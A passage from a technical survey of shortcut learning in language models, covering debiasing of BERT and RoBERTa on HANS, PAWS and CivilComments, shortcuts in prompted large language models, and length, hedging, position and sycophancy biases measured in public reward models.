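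These comparisons may also favor BERT because RoBERTa-large helped select the generated pairs. Some of RoBERTa-large's knowledge may have reached BERT through the data, and RoBERTa-large could hardly learn much from pairs it had helped select. Wu and colleagues did not test for this.

Wang and colleagues found one exception to this pattern when they applied PoE with the fourth layer's predictions, which added 1.7 points on RoBERTa but only 0.3 on BERT. In 2019, Clark and colleagues had likewise gained more from debiasing on BERT than on a weaker recurrent model.

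### Where debiasing kept its value

CivilComments, a collection of online comments labelled toxic or not toxic, is a real counterpart to the example in the previous section. In the version that Ravuru and Srivastava used, annotators also marked mentions of eight identities, such as Christian, Muslim, black or LGBTQ. Pairing each label with each identity gives 16 groups, and the score is the lowest accuracy among them.

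UNMASK found ten features in CivilComments without access to the identity labels. Six contain identity words and together cover six of the eight identities, and the others include insults and frequent use of "you". Better pretraining did not weaken these associations, as BERT and RoBERTa used all ten features to almost the same degree. In one run of each model, editing out racial and ethnic identifiers lowered the predicted probability of "toxic" by 48.5 points on BERT and 47.8 on RoBERTa.

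The best method here was deep feature reweighting (DFR), which retrains only the final layer on balanced groups. The following results use the same ten features for both models.

| Backbone | Ordinary | DFR | Gain | Share of headroom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 58.97 | 70.67 | 11.7 | 29% |
| RoBERTa-base | 55.66 | 72.12 | 16.5 | 37% |

In Ravuru and Srivastava's tests on CivilComments, RoBERTa scored lower than BERT before debiasing. Five of the six debiasing methods improved RoBERTa more than BERT, and weighted PoE improved both by about 6 points.

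Ravuru and Srivastava suggest that stronger pretraining goes with deeper absorption of demographic shortcuts. That would fit the idea that pretraining can make a shortcut easier to extract, but their results have another possible explanation. Before debiasing, BERT was least accurate on toxic comments that mention Christians. It mislabeled some of them as harmless, whereas a model that treats any mention of an identity as a sign of toxicity would be expected to label them toxic. Retraining on balanced groups, in which half the comments are toxic, makes a model more likely to label comments toxic. This could raise accuracy on such a group even if identity words influenced the model as much as before. The study does not separate this effect from a reduced reliance on identity words.

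DFR's success shows that the fixed RoBERTa vectors contained enough information for 72% on the worst group, although the original final layer reached only 56%. The same method failed in language inference, where it left RoBERTa about where ordinary fine-tuning had and lowered BERT's MNLI score by 3.4 points without making the model more robust. Ravuru and Srivastava attribute the difference to MNLI's shortcuts, which spread over three labels and several kinds of sentence structure, too much for a new final layer to correct. A developer therefore cannot choose a debiasing method by its results on another task.

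Debiasing also remained useful on PAWS, the paraphrase test on which stronger pretrained models did hardly any better. Wang and colleagues trained on Quora question pairs (QQP) and also tested their method on fact-checking, using a test set built so that the claim alone gives no clue to the answer. The gains below are calculated from the accuracies.

| Test | Backbone | Ordinary | Self-debiased | Gain | Share of headroom |
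|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAWS | BERT-base | 33.5 | 59.8 | 26.3 | 40% |
| PAWS | RoBERTa-base | 40.1 | 60.5 | 20.4 | 34% |
| Fact-checking | BERT-base | 64.4 | 71.9 | 7.5 | 21% |
| Fact-checking | RoBERTa-base | 66.3 | 72.9 | 6.6 | 20% |

The gain on PAWS shrank a little but was still more than four times RoBERTa's gain on HANS. Debiasing also lowered accuracy on QQP, from 91.5% to 89.2% on RoBERTa and from 91.0% to 88.4% on BERT. The PoE variant did worse on both datasets, raising RoBERTa's PAWS accuracy by 18.4 points to 58.5% (the paper prints the gain as 14.4) and lowering its QQP accuracy to 82.7%.

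A PAWS score of 60% is still poor. A model that always answered "not a paraphrase" would score 72% on the 677-pair version of the test, though that figure may be different for the test set of about 8,000 pairs that Wang and colleagues list. They do not report results for paraphrases and non-paraphrases separately, so some of the 20 points may come from the model answering "paraphrase" less often.

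### Why the gain shrinks

The simplest explanation for the smaller gains on HANS is that RoBERTa makes fewer errors to correct. If a method corrects a fixed share of a model's errors, its gain shrinks in proportion to the number of errors. Weighted PoE corrected 26% of BERT's errors. The same rate would have added 6.7 points to RoBERTa, instead of the actual 4.1. At their own BERT rates, self-debiasing would have added 7.2 points instead of 4.6, and cleaned data would have added 5.2 points to RoBERTa-base instead of 5.0. Having fewer errors to correct is enough alone to explain nearly all of the decline for cleaned data, about two thirds for weighted PoE and about half for self-debiasing. The same explanation also fits CivilComments, where RoBERTa had more room to improve and gained more.

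Another possibility is that RoBERTa relies less on the shortcut, so debiasing has less reliance to remove. This fits the lexical overlap pairs, where RoBERTa without debiasing already rejects 80% of the misleading examples. It does not fit the subsequence and constituent pairs, because RoBERTa still accepts most of those and debiasing removes only a small part of that reliance. RoBERTa also did not seem much less sensitive than BERT when UNMASK edited out word overlap. For the two features based on a high share of words in common, the test statistics were 4.2 and 3.5 on RoBERTa, compared with 4.5 and 3.9 on BERT.

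Ravuru and Srivastava also measured how much debiasing reduces the effect of such edits, though only on BERT. PoE reduced the average effect by 52%, with wide variation between runs. DFR reduced it by 62% but did not help on HANS. A model's predictions can therefore change less under the edits and still be wrong where the shortcut gives the wrong answer, presumably because the model has learned nothing to use instead.

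Another possible explanation, which none of these papers tests, is that debiasing and better pretraining both help the model learn from the same training examples. Reweighting and PoE give counterexamples more weight, while a better-pretrained encoder, according to Tu and colleagues, learns more from them at their ordinary weight. If both methods rely on the same few hundred pairs, their benefits overlap, and the combined gain is smaller than the sum of the separate gains.

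Several results agree with this inference. RoBERTa and debiasing both help least on the subsequence and constituent heuristics, which have very few counterexamples in MNLI. On PAWS, where better pretraining gave almost no improvement, self-debiasing kept most of its gain. Cleaned data, which adds new pairs instead of drawing more from the old ones, gained as large a share of the headroom on RoBERTa-base as on BERT, while the two methods that used MNLI unchanged gained a smaller share. But subsequence and constituent pairs may simply be harder, and three studies with different baselines are weak evidence that cleaned data holds up better than the other methods. A direct test would repeat Tu and colleagues' removal experiment with PoE as well as ordinary fine-tuning. If the explanation is right, the gain from PoE should disappear along with RoBERTa's advantage on HANS.

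### A higher score with the shortcut still inside

All these comparisons use a higher test score as a sign that the model is less biased. Mendelson and Belinkov (2021), in *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, checked this by examining BERT's internal vectors. They trained a linear classifier, called a probe, to predict from a model's sentence vector whether all the hypothesis's words occur in the premise. They measured description length, as Lovering and colleagues had, but reported it as compression, which is the number of bits needed to encode the answers without the vector (one per example) divided by the number needed with it. Higher compression means the property is easier to extract.

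| BERT-base | Compression, full overlap | Accuracy, non-entailed lexical-overlap pairs in HANS |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 1.4 | – |
| Pretrained only | 1.9 | – |
| Fine-tuned on MNLI | 3.2 | 38.9 |
| PoE with overlap features | 4.0 | 65.3 |
| Debiased focal loss with a very small bias model | 4.9 | 74.0 |

A compression of 3.2 means about 0.31 bits per example, and 4.9 means about 0.20. All eight debiased models that Mendelson and Belinkov trained on MNLI did better than the ordinary model on these HANS pairs, and the overlap feature was easier to extract from all of them. Extractability also rose as they strengthened the debiased focal loss. Across datasets and biases, six of seven correlations between robustness and extractability were positive, ranging from 0.29 to 0.76, while the correlation for negation words on MNLI was −0.26. Each correlation is based on only six to eight models,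 so its sign is more reliable than its size.

Information that a probe can find need not affect the model's answers. A model may even have to detect overlap to avoid being misled by it, and Mendelson and Belinkov note that easier extraction is not necessarily harmful. But the result rules out the assumption that debiasing erases the shortcut. Anyone who later fine-tunes the debiased model on new data with the same artifact would start from vectors in which overlap is easier to find than it was before debiasing. Mendelson and Belinkov tested only BERT, so it is unknown whether a stronger pretrained model would change this result.

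Ravichander, Stacey and Rei (2023), in *When and Why Does Bias Mitigation Work?*, studied models' behaviour instead of their internal vectors. They built six small tasks, each with one feature that determines the label and two planted biases, and debiased BERT against only one of the two. In the lexical task, the model has to recognise synonyms, as in "What the group hate most is the sickness" and the same sentence with "illness". The targeted bias replaces "hate" with "like" for one label and with "love" for the other. The other, hidden bias adds an opening phrase to each sentence, and the two phrases match only when the label is entailment.

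Reliance on a bias is the probability that the model's answer agrees with it. At 0.5 the bias has no influence, and at 1 it determines every answer. The table gives the results before and after debiasing by reweighting.

| Task | Targeted bias | Hidden bias | Accuracy without either bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare two numbers | 0.99 → 0.50 | 0.53 → 0.59 | 94.5% → 94.0% |
| Synonyms | 0.90 → 0.49 | 0.75 → 1.00 | 67.6% → 67.1% |
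| Logical "and" and "or" | 0.85 → 0.49 | 0.64 → 0.90 | 100% → 99.7% |
| Commonsense | 0.92 → 0.47 | 0.73 → 1.00 | 50.2% → 51.1% |

Debiasing removed the targeted bias every time, so a test like HANS, which checks for one known shortcut, would have shown a success. But the model shifted its reliance to the hidden bias in three of these four tasks, and it did not get noticeably better at any of the four. PoE had much the same effect in the synonym and commonsense tasks. A third method, confidence regularisation, shifted reliance less but removed less of the targeted bias in some tasks.

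A model that can do the task may still rely on a second shortcut. BERT solved the logic task perfectly without the biases, yet it followed the hidden bias more after debiasing. A stronger backbone may not prevent this, although Ravichander and colleagues tested only BERT. Their biases are also artificially clean, and a real dataset may not contain a second shortcut as convenient as a matching phrase.

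Real inference data show a milder form of the same problem. In *An Empirical Study on Model-agnostic Debiasing Strategies for Robust Natural Language Inference*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2020) debiased BERT against word overlap with PoE and tested it on several other sets as well. They also tested RoBERTa without debiasing.

| Test | BERT-base | BERT-base, PoE for overlap | RoBERTa-base |
|---|---|---|---|
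| HANS | 63.8 | 71.0 | 72.0 |
| SNLI pairs a hypothesis-only classifier gets wrong | 72.2 | 71.4 | 76.6 |
| MNLI pairs that go against surface patterns | 73.9 | 70.1 | 80.9 |
| Pairs with misleading vocabulary | 65.4 | 64.2 | 74.1 |
| Synonyms and antonyms | 85.6 | 87.8 | 89.6 |
| MNLI pairs with premise and hypothesis swapped | 82.6 | 81.7 | 85.3 |
| Average of four other inference datasets | 58.0 | 56.6 | 62.0 |
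| MNLI | 83.5 | 82.8 | 87.4 |

Debiasing raised the HANS score by 7 points, and switching from BERT to RoBERTa raised it by 8. RoBERTa also beat BERT on the other seven rows of the table, while debiasing lowered the score on six of them. Most of these losses are about a point and could be noise, and the largest, 3.8 points, comes from a set of only about 370 pairs. Liu and colleagues avoided most of the losses by combining three BERT models, each reweighted against a different artifact. The combination scored 72.5% on HANS and 84.5% on MNLI, but a single RoBERTa model with ordinary fine-tuning scored higher on every row except HANS.

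## 2022 to 2026: language models that are prompted instead of fine-tuned

A large language model can answer inference questions without fine-tuning on inference data. The researcher writes a prompt containing the task, premise and hypothesis, and the model's weights stay unchanged. A zero-shot prompt contains only the question, while a few-shot prompt adds a few solved examples. Learning from these examples is called in-context learning.

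When a prompted model makes a systematic error, the cause must lie in its pretraining, in later training such as instruction tuning, or in the examples in the prompt. Datasets once used for fine-tuning, such as MNLI, can still be a source because developers may include them in later training. *Shortcut Learning of Large Language Models in Natural Language Understanding*, a review by Du, He and colleagues (2022), still described the problem as reliance on dataset bias and artifacts, but experiments a year later pointed to pretraining.

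### True statements that do not follow

In *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks*, McKenna, Li and colleagues (2023) tested whether models accept a hypothesis because it appeared in their training text, regardless of the premise. They call this attestation bias. They tested LLaMA-65B and PaLM-540B, which were only pretrained, and GPT-3.5, which was also instruction-tuned and trained on human feedback.

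The 1,784 test pairs came from Levy/Holt, a dataset in which the premise and hypothesis mention the same two things but differ in the relation between them. In these pairs, entailment holds in only one direction. For example, buying a company entails owning it, but owning it does not entail having bought it.

To separate memory from inference, the researchers first showed each model the hypothesis alone and asked whether it was true, false or unknown. They then replaced the relation in the premise with a random one:

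- Original premise: "George Bush was the Governor of Texas"
- Random premise: "George Bush resided in Texas"
- Hypothesis: "George Bush is a politician from Texas"

The hypothesis is true, and the original premise entails it. The random premise does not, because most people who live in Texas are not politicians. A model that relies on memory will predict entailment in both cases.

With random premises, GPT-3.5 wrongly accepted as entailed 41.3% of the hypotheses that it classified as true and 18.8% of the others, a ratio of 2.2. The ratio was 1.9 for LLaMA and 2.0 for PaLM. In a manual check, 9.6% of the random premises entailed the hypothesis by accident, but these could explain GPT-3.5's gap only if nearly all of them involved hypotheses that it classified as true. Telling GPT-3.5 to ignore whether the statements were true lowered the rates only slightly, to 39.0% and 17.6%.

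McKenna and colleagues attribute this bias to pretraining, since the two models without later training had it too. The prompt's four solved examples probably did not teach it. Two had well-known facts about Google and YouTube as hypotheses, and two had unverifiable claims about someone called John. One hypothesis of each kind was entailed, so knowing whether a hypothesis was true did not help predict its label.

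Names seem to trigger recall of what the models memorised. "India exports tons of rice" entails "India exports rice", and the inference holds for any other exporter and product. Yet the models recognised fewer entailments after the researchers changed the names. The table gives the percentage of entailed pairs that each model recognised.

| Names in the pair | LLaMA-65B | GPT-3.5 | PaLM-540B |
|---|---|---|---|
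| Original | 68.4 | 92.3 | 76.2 |
| Placeholders such as "location X" | 66.9 | 75.7 | 50.8 |
| Rare names | 63.8 | 66.5 | 58.7 |
| Common names | 53.7 | 55.3 | 52.4 |

Common names lowered scores more than rare ones, perhaps because models have learned enough about a place like Helsinki to rate the claim that it exports Granny Smith apples as unlikely. But the effect depends on the dataset. On RTE-1, an older test with more varied sentences, common names lowered GPT-3.5's score by 16 points, but LLaMA's by only 1 and PaLM's by only 2.

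### Rare and common words

McKenna and colleagues found a second bias, based on word frequency. Specific statements tend to entail general ones, as sprinting entails running, and specific words tend to be rarer. A model can therefore often guess the direction of an entailment by checking whether the premise uses the rarer expression. They estimated frequencies from Google's counts of phrases in books, because the models' training text was secret or too large to search.

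They again used random premises, this time with placeholders for names, so the models could hardly rely on memory. LLaMA, GPT-3.5 and PaLM wrongly accepted 1.6, 1.8 and 2.0 times as many hypotheses when the premise was the rarer expression. The prompt may have contributed to this, because in one of its examples "drove to the mall" entails the more common "went to the mall".

To measure how much each bias hurts performance, they compared scores on pairs where the bias gives the right answer with scores on pairs where it gives the wrong one. A score of 0 corresponds to random guessing and 100 to a perfect classifier.

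| Model | Memory right | Memory wrong | Frequency right | Frequency wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 65.5 | 8.1 | 42.1 | 32.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | 85.0 | 10.8 | 53.5 | 43.2 |
| PaLM-540B | 79.1 | 31.5 | 63.3 | 53.0 |

Memory mattered far more than frequency, with gaps of 48 to 74 points compared with about 10, though book counts are only a crude proxy for frequency in the training text. GPT-4 had the same weakness in a smaller zero-shot test. On examples where relying on memory gave the wrong answer, its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 67.6, compared with 62.0 for always answering "entailment".

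Replacing the names with placeholders is a simple form of debiasing, and it narrowed the memory gap for all three models. But only LLaMA gained more points on the misleading pairs (26) than it lost on the others (13). PaLM gained 15 and lost 21, and GPT-3.5 gained 8 and lost 18. Blocking a shortcut helps little if the model has no better way to do the task, as with the weak recurrent model of 2019.

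*Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (2026) also avoids retraining. It edits the shortcut in an input in several ways and combines the model's predictions on the edited versions. This reduced shortcut reliance even in zero-shot models, but as with the older methods, someone must know the shortcut beforehand.

### Shortcuts planted in the prompt

The examples in a prompt form a tiny training set, which can have its own artifacts. In *Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners*, Tang, Kong and colleagues (2023) gave models four solved examples of a task, such as judging whether a film review is positive, and deliberately added a cue to the examples with one of the labels. The cue was either a common word or the sentence "This is a shortcut." They then added the same cue to test items with a different label, so that following it would give the wrong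 answer.

The table averages their results for four sizes of OPT, a family of open language models, over three sentiment datasets and one offensive-language dataset. The drops are in percentage points.

| Model | Accuracy without the cue | Drop with the word | Drop with the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | 84.1 | 8.8 | 29.6 |
| OPT-2.7B | 82.7 | 5.4 | 30.9 |
| OPT-6.7B | 86.8 | 9.4 | 29.5 |
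| OPT-13B | 90.0 | 18.9 | 32.9 |

Tang and colleagues conclude that larger models are more likely to use shortcuts in prompts. When the cue was a single word, the largest model lost about twice as much as any other, which partly supports this. A sentence was a stronger cue, but its effect hardly depended on model size. In GPT-2, an older family, the large version lost 34 points on average to the single-word cue and the base version lost only 1. But the base version was close to chance even without the cue, so it had learned little from the examples, and the cue had little to displace.

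Models also picked up the cue from very few examples. When Tang and colleagues used eight examples, accuracy fell more if they planted the cue in one than if they planted it in four.

A larger model may follow a planted cue more because it uses its context better. *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* (2024), a survey, suggests that larger models are better at learning new links between inputs and labels from examples, including unintended ones. *Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?* (2024) gives a theoretical explanation, in which small models concentrate on the most important features while large models cover more features and are therefore easier to distract.

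This is the opposite of the trend in fine-tuning, where more pretraining made RoBERTa models favour grammatical rules over surface ones. The two settings differ in what the model can learn from the examples. Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) found in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* that randomly labelling the examples barely hurt the performance of 12 models, including GPT-3. The models mainly used the examples to learn which labels exist, what the texts look like and how to format the answer. A model that learns so little about the task itself from its prompt may still copy a cue that appears in both the examples and the question.

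### HANS without fine-tuning

*Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?* (Yuan, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) tested chat models released in 2023 on HANS. The table shows the models' zero-shot accuracies, with the overall and entailed columns averaged over the three heuristics.

| Model | MNLI | HANS | Entailed pairs | Non-entailed: lexical overlap | Non-entailed: subsequence | Non-entailed: constituent |
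|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 85.6 | 90 | 96 | 100.0 | 73.5 | 80.0 |
| Gemini-Pro | 76.2 | 74 | 83 | 97.7 | 48.6 | 47.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 49.4 | 68 | 54 | 96.2 | 73.9 | 75.9 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 56.7 | 63 | 65 | 83.8 | 58.3 | 40.2 |
| Llama-2-Chat-7B | 42.1 | 54 | 70 | 40.0 | 46.4 | 25.4 |
| Llama-2-Chat-13B | 54.3 | 57 | 98 | 42.2 | 6.0 | 0.8 |
| Llama-2-Chat-70B | 57.7 | 56 | 69 | 40.7 | 53.8 | 34.9 |

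GPT-4 scored higher on HANS than fine-tuned RoBERTa-large (77% to 82%) but lower on MNLI (85.6% against about 90%). We would expect this from a model that has learned the language well but has not been fitted to the labelling habits of MNLI's crowdworkers. However, larger models did not always score higher. Llama-2-Chat-13B has about a hundred times as many parameters as RoBERTa-base but scored well below it, and its pattern of answers was much like BERT's in 2019.

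The four best models all did best on lexical overlap, as RoBERTa had. RoBERTa may have shown this pattern because MNLI contains very few counterexamples to the other two heuristics, subsequence and constituent. But the four models showed it without being fine-tuned for this test, which makes it more likely that subsequence and constituent pairs are harder in themselves.

Yuan and colleagues report that larger Llama 2 models rely more on shortcuts, but the zero-shot scores do not support this. Average accuracy on the non-entailed pairs in HANS was 37% for the 7B model, 16% for the 13B and 43% for the 70B. With three solved examples from MNLI in the prompt, accuracy fell steadily with size, from 56% for the 7B model to 24% for the 13B and 3% for the 70B. The 70B model then answered "entailment" to nearly every pair in HANS. The examples may have strengthened its reliance on overlap between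 the two sentences, or made it more likely to answer "entailment" in general. When asked to reason step by step, without examples, the 70B model scored 47%. The same request raised GPT-4's accuracy on non-entailed constituent pairs from 80% to 94% but lowered it on subsequence pairs from 73.5% to 61.3%.

Negation also misled GPT-4. When Yuan and colleagues added a remark such as "and green is not red" to MNLI hypotheses, its accuracy fell from 85.6% to 54.3%, and it answered "contradiction" more often. Some of this drop comes from the odd text itself rather than a negation shortcut, since adding remarks without negation, such as "and red is red" repeated five times, lowered accuracy to 67.4%.

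*Lost in Inference* (Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues, 2024) tested newer base models, without instruction tuning. Llama 3.1 405B beat the 70B version, which beat the 8B, on HANS, MNLI and most of the other inference sets. The models mostly did poorly with no examples in the prompt, but much better with a single solved one. Examples had also slightly raised the HANS scores of the two smaller Llama 2 chat models, but not the score of Llama 2 70B chat.

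The hardest set was Adversarial NLI, for which people wrote hypotheses meant to fool existing models. No model exceeded 70% on its third and hardest round. On MNLI, many of the remaining answers marked wrong may be defensible. Madaan and colleagues examined 40 wrong answers from the 405B model and found some ambiguity in every pair. When they relabelled a contested subset of MNLI by the majority vote of 100 people, 32% of the labels changed and the model's accuracy rose from 64.0% to 69.7%. Part of the remaining error on MNLI therefore comes from human disagreement, which debiasing cannot remove.

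### Whether models had seen the tests

HANS and MNLI have been public for years, so they could be in the pretraining text. Madaan and colleagues searched for this by computing what share of each test item lies in runs of eight tokens that also occur in the pretraining data. They then calculated

estimated gain = accuracy on the whole test − accuracy on items below a given level of overlap.

HANS had almost no overlapping items. Large parts of MNLI and SNLI overlapped, probably because their premises come from public texts, but accuracy was no higher on the overlapping items.

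The check covered only two models, both trained by the researchers, because it required access to the training data. The smaller model scored at chance on HANS, MNLI and SNLI, so only the larger one could have shown an inflated score. Matching runs of eight tokens also misses new sentences generated from HANS's templates. GPT-4's training data are secret, so the best evidence that it did not memorise HANS is indirect. It scored 100% on one kind of non-entailed pair and 73.5% on another, and a model that had memorised HANS would probably not show that gap.

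Writing new items avoids the problem. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026) removes words that people need to find the answer, or changes the word order, and then tests models on the altered inputs. A model that still answers correctly must be using something else. All eight language models showed the same shortcut pattern on 368 newly written pairs, some in the style of MNLI and some without its cues, so memorised test items cannot be the whole explanation. The changes also did little to reduce the models' accuracy on a set of biomedical questions without such cues, but the models could often answer those from medical knowledge alone.

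### Tests of newer models

More recent tests include cases where grammar or given facts conflict with what a model learned to expect in training. *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (2025) tests models on plausible and implausible sentences with clauses nested inside one another. A model that guesses who did what from general knowledge should do worse on the implausible sentences. At the sixth level of complexity, Claude answered only 18.0% of the hard questions correctly for plausible sentences and 15.6% for implausible ones. When it reasoned before answering, it reached 58.8% and 60.8%. On easy questions, reasoning improved its results by 49 points for implausible sentences and 14 for plausible ones, which suggests that it relied less on plausibility. Gemini and DeepSeek instead gained more on plausible sentences.

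*The Table Says Otherwise* (2026) is close to a modern test for attestation bias. It changes the facts in a table and checks whether models answer from the table or from memory. Models mostly followed the table when they only had to read one cell, but on harder questions accuracy fell by 20 points for Qwen3.5-9B and by 32 for Gemma-4-E2B-it, both small models. Stronger models followed longer chains of reasoning through the tables, but neither their greater ability nor instruction tuning removed the gap. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu proposes that such errors occur when an association that is very frequent in pretraining overrides a less familiar condition in the question, even if the model has the knowledge to answer correctly.

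### How far the source of bias has moved

Errors based on factual knowledge now come largely from pretraining. Attestation bias can look like the old hypothesis-only artifact because both let a model answer without reading the premise. *Explicit Inductive Inference using Large Language Models* (2024) traces attestation bias to facts stored in pretraining and the hypothesis-only artifact to labelled data. The experiments with base models support this for attestation bias, although McKenna and colleagues could not look up the training text and inferred its contents from the models' answers.

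The evidence on word overlap and negation is only suggestive, because a chat model that follows these shortcuts may have learned them from ordinary text or from inference datasets during later training. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* tests models on new items, so they can't have memorised the answers, but they could still have learned the shortcuts from MNLI's training set.

Dataset artifacts also persist, because developers can reintroduce them with synthetic data. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* had GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B write hypotheses from the instructions given to SNLI's crowdworkers. Classifiers given only these hypotheses picked the right label 86% to 96% of the time, compared with 67% for the simpler classifier that Gururangan and colleagues trained on the original SNLI. A model fine-tuned on such data could therefore exploit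 artifacts at least as useful for predicting labels as those in the crowdworkers' hypotheses.

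## 2023 to 2026: artifacts that remain in reward models on stronger backbones

Most reward models still learn from labelled comparisons, so they can learn shortcuts from artifacts in those comparisons, as BERT did from artifacts in MNLI. Public reward models differ in their training data as well as their backbones, which makes it harder to test whether a stronger backbone weakens these shortcuts. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five public reward models for biases related to length, hedging, answer position, agreement with the user and writing style.

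| Reward model | Backbone | Training pipeline | RewardBench 2 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | DeBERTa-v3-large | OpenAssistant, 2023 | 26.4 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | Qwen3-0.6B | Skywork-Reward-V2 | 69.8 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | Qwen3-8B | Skywork-Reward-V2 | 85.4 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | Skywork-Reward-V2 | 89.4 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Allen AI | 79.8 |

RewardBench 2 is a benchmark in which each prompt has a preferred response and one or more rejected ones. DeBERTa, an encoder like BERT and RoBERTa, gives the two kinds of response nearly the same average score, 0.514 for preferred and 0.509 for rejected. The other four models were near the top of the benchmark's leaderboard, with Skywork-Llama-8B in first place.

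### Length

A test for length bias has to vary length while keeping quality fixed. Fein and colleagues used grade-school maths problems, because a long solution can be as correct as a short one. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct attempted each problem 100 times, and the researchers picked one correct and one incorrect solution to each, averaging 171 and 184 words respectively. The same model then rewrote the correct solution more verbosely, averaging 477 words. A reward model unaffected by length should prefer the correct solution to the incorrect one just as often after the rewrite.

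| Reward model | Concise correct solution wins | Verbose correct solution wins | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | +34.2 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | −11.8 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | −13.9 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | −7.5 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | −25.0 |

DeBERTa performed at chance when the two solutions were about equally long, so its 84% score on the verbose versions comes from their length. The four newer models favor concise solutions instead. AllenAI-Llama-8B preferred a concise wrong solution to a verbose correct one 44% of the time.

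Fein and colleagues attribute this reversal to the training data, which the developers of the newer models had curated to remove the preference for length. They did not test this by training a model on uncurated data. The rewriting could also have introduced mistakes, since the prompt only told an 8-billion-parameter model to keep the answer the same. But mistakes in the rewrites would not explain why removing a length-related direction from the activations closed most of the gap for three of the four newer models.

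On RewardBench 2, all five models still tend to give longer responses higher rewards. The rank correlation between reward and length is 0.61 for DeBERTa and between 0.27 and 0.47 for the others. This does not contradict the maths test, because longer responses in a benchmark may also be better. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites evidence that reward rises with length when the extra words add information, so some of the correlation is legitimate. In that evidence, the rise flattens beyond roughly 100 tokens.

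Pooling different prompts can also inflate the correlation between reward and length, since some prompts may need longer answers that also tend to score higher. Fein and colleagues checked this with 64 responses to each of 512 open-ended instructions. The absolute correlation averaged 0.32 across all prompts together, but only 0.10 among responses to the same prompt. The within-prompt correlation matters more to a developer who uses a reward model to choose among responses to one prompt. It was slightly negative for AllenAI-Llama-8B (−0.06) and positive for the other four models (0.07 to 0.17). So the Skywork models give lower scores to verbose maths solutions but slightly higher scores to longer answers to open-ended instructions.

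### Hedging

A reward model should prefer a correct answer to a wrong one even if the correct answer begins with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". To test this, Fein and colleagues added that phrase to answers from four question collections covering maths, general knowledge, academic subjects and mixed reasoning tasks. The first two columns below are simple averages over the four collections, calculated from their results. The last column gives the accuracy lost when only the correct answer is hedged.

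| Reward model | Hedged wrong answer beats direct wrong answer | Hedged correct answer beats direct wrong answer | Loss of accuracy, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 34% | 40% | 9.4 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 5% | 28% | 30.6 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 13% | 53% | 23.1 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 5% | 46% | 27.1 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 26% | 52% | 22.6 |

The paper reports the average loss as 22.6%, but this is in percentage points, since it is the mean of the last column. Accuracy fell from about 66% to about 44%, a relative loss of about a third.

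DeBERTa lost the least accuracy, partly because it was near 50% without hedging and had little to lose. But it also had the weakest preference for direct wording. When both answers were wrong, it chose the hedged one 34% of the time, compared with 5% to 26% for the newer models. The newer models are more biased on this measure, the reverse of the trend on HANS.

Some preference for directness is reasonable, because a direct correct answer is more useful than a hedged one, but a good reward model would apply it mainly to answers it can identify as correct. On the maths questions, the newer models preferred the direct version of the correct answer at least 99.4% of the time, even when they had ranked a wrong answer above the correct one. The bias was less consistent on other material. On a set of general-knowledge questions, AllenAI-Llama-8B preferred the hedged version of a wrong answer 63%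 of the time.

A second test added "confidence: low", "medium" or "high" to correct answers and recorded which version got the highest reward. Fein and colleagues computed the rank correlation between the confidence level in that version and whether the reward model had ranked the correct answer first. The correlation would be high for a reward model that favoured high confidence only on questions where it ranked the correct answer first. It was 0.00 for DeBERTa, 0.07 for Skywork-Qwen-0.6B, 0.18 for Skywork-Qwen-8B, 0.27 for AllenAI-Llama-8B and 0.35 for Skywork-Llama-8B. The newer models therefore match confidence to correctness somewhat better, even though they penalise hedging more.

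### Answer position and agreement with the user

The reward for the right answer should not depend on the order of the options. Fein and colleagues moved the correct option through positions A to D in multiple-choice questions, and between first and last place when the options were listed within a sentence.

To test for sycophancy, they added a suggested answer to the user's message, in the form "I think the answer is…". They used only questions that the reward model had answered correctly without a suggestion, so agreeing with a wrong suggestion means switching from a right answer to a wrong one. The table reports position results as averages over the question sets and agreement results as overall rates.

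| Reward model | Variation over positions A–D (standard deviation) | Gap between first and last place | Agrees with a wrong suggestion | Agrees with a correct suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 22.3 points | 23.3 points | 63.3% | 60.2% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 9.8 | 9.6 | 43.1% | 84.0% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 5.4 | 5.8 | 23.7% | 95.9% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 4.5 | 7.3 | 30.8% | 89.3% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 8.3 | 7.7 | 58.3% | 99.6% |

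An option's position in a list affects the newer models much less than it affects DeBERTa. DeBERTa favours the last option, while the others favour the first. These are averages, and the effect varies widely between subjects. Skywork-Llama-8B, for example, has a position gap of 24 points on maths and none on the mixed reasoning tasks.

DeBERTa agreed with the user about equally often whether the user was right or wrong, so its agreement doesn't indicate whether an answer is correct. AllenAI-Llama-8B accepted nearly every correct suggestion but also 58% of the wrong ones. Skywork-Qwen-8B was best at distinguishing correct suggestions from wrong ones, though it still abandoned a correct answer in almost a quarter of cases.

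Part of this may be instability rather than deference to the user. Skywork-Llama-8B moved away from the right answer 11% of the time even when the user had suggested it, so any change to the prompt might cause some errors. A control that adds an irrelevant sentence would show how many.

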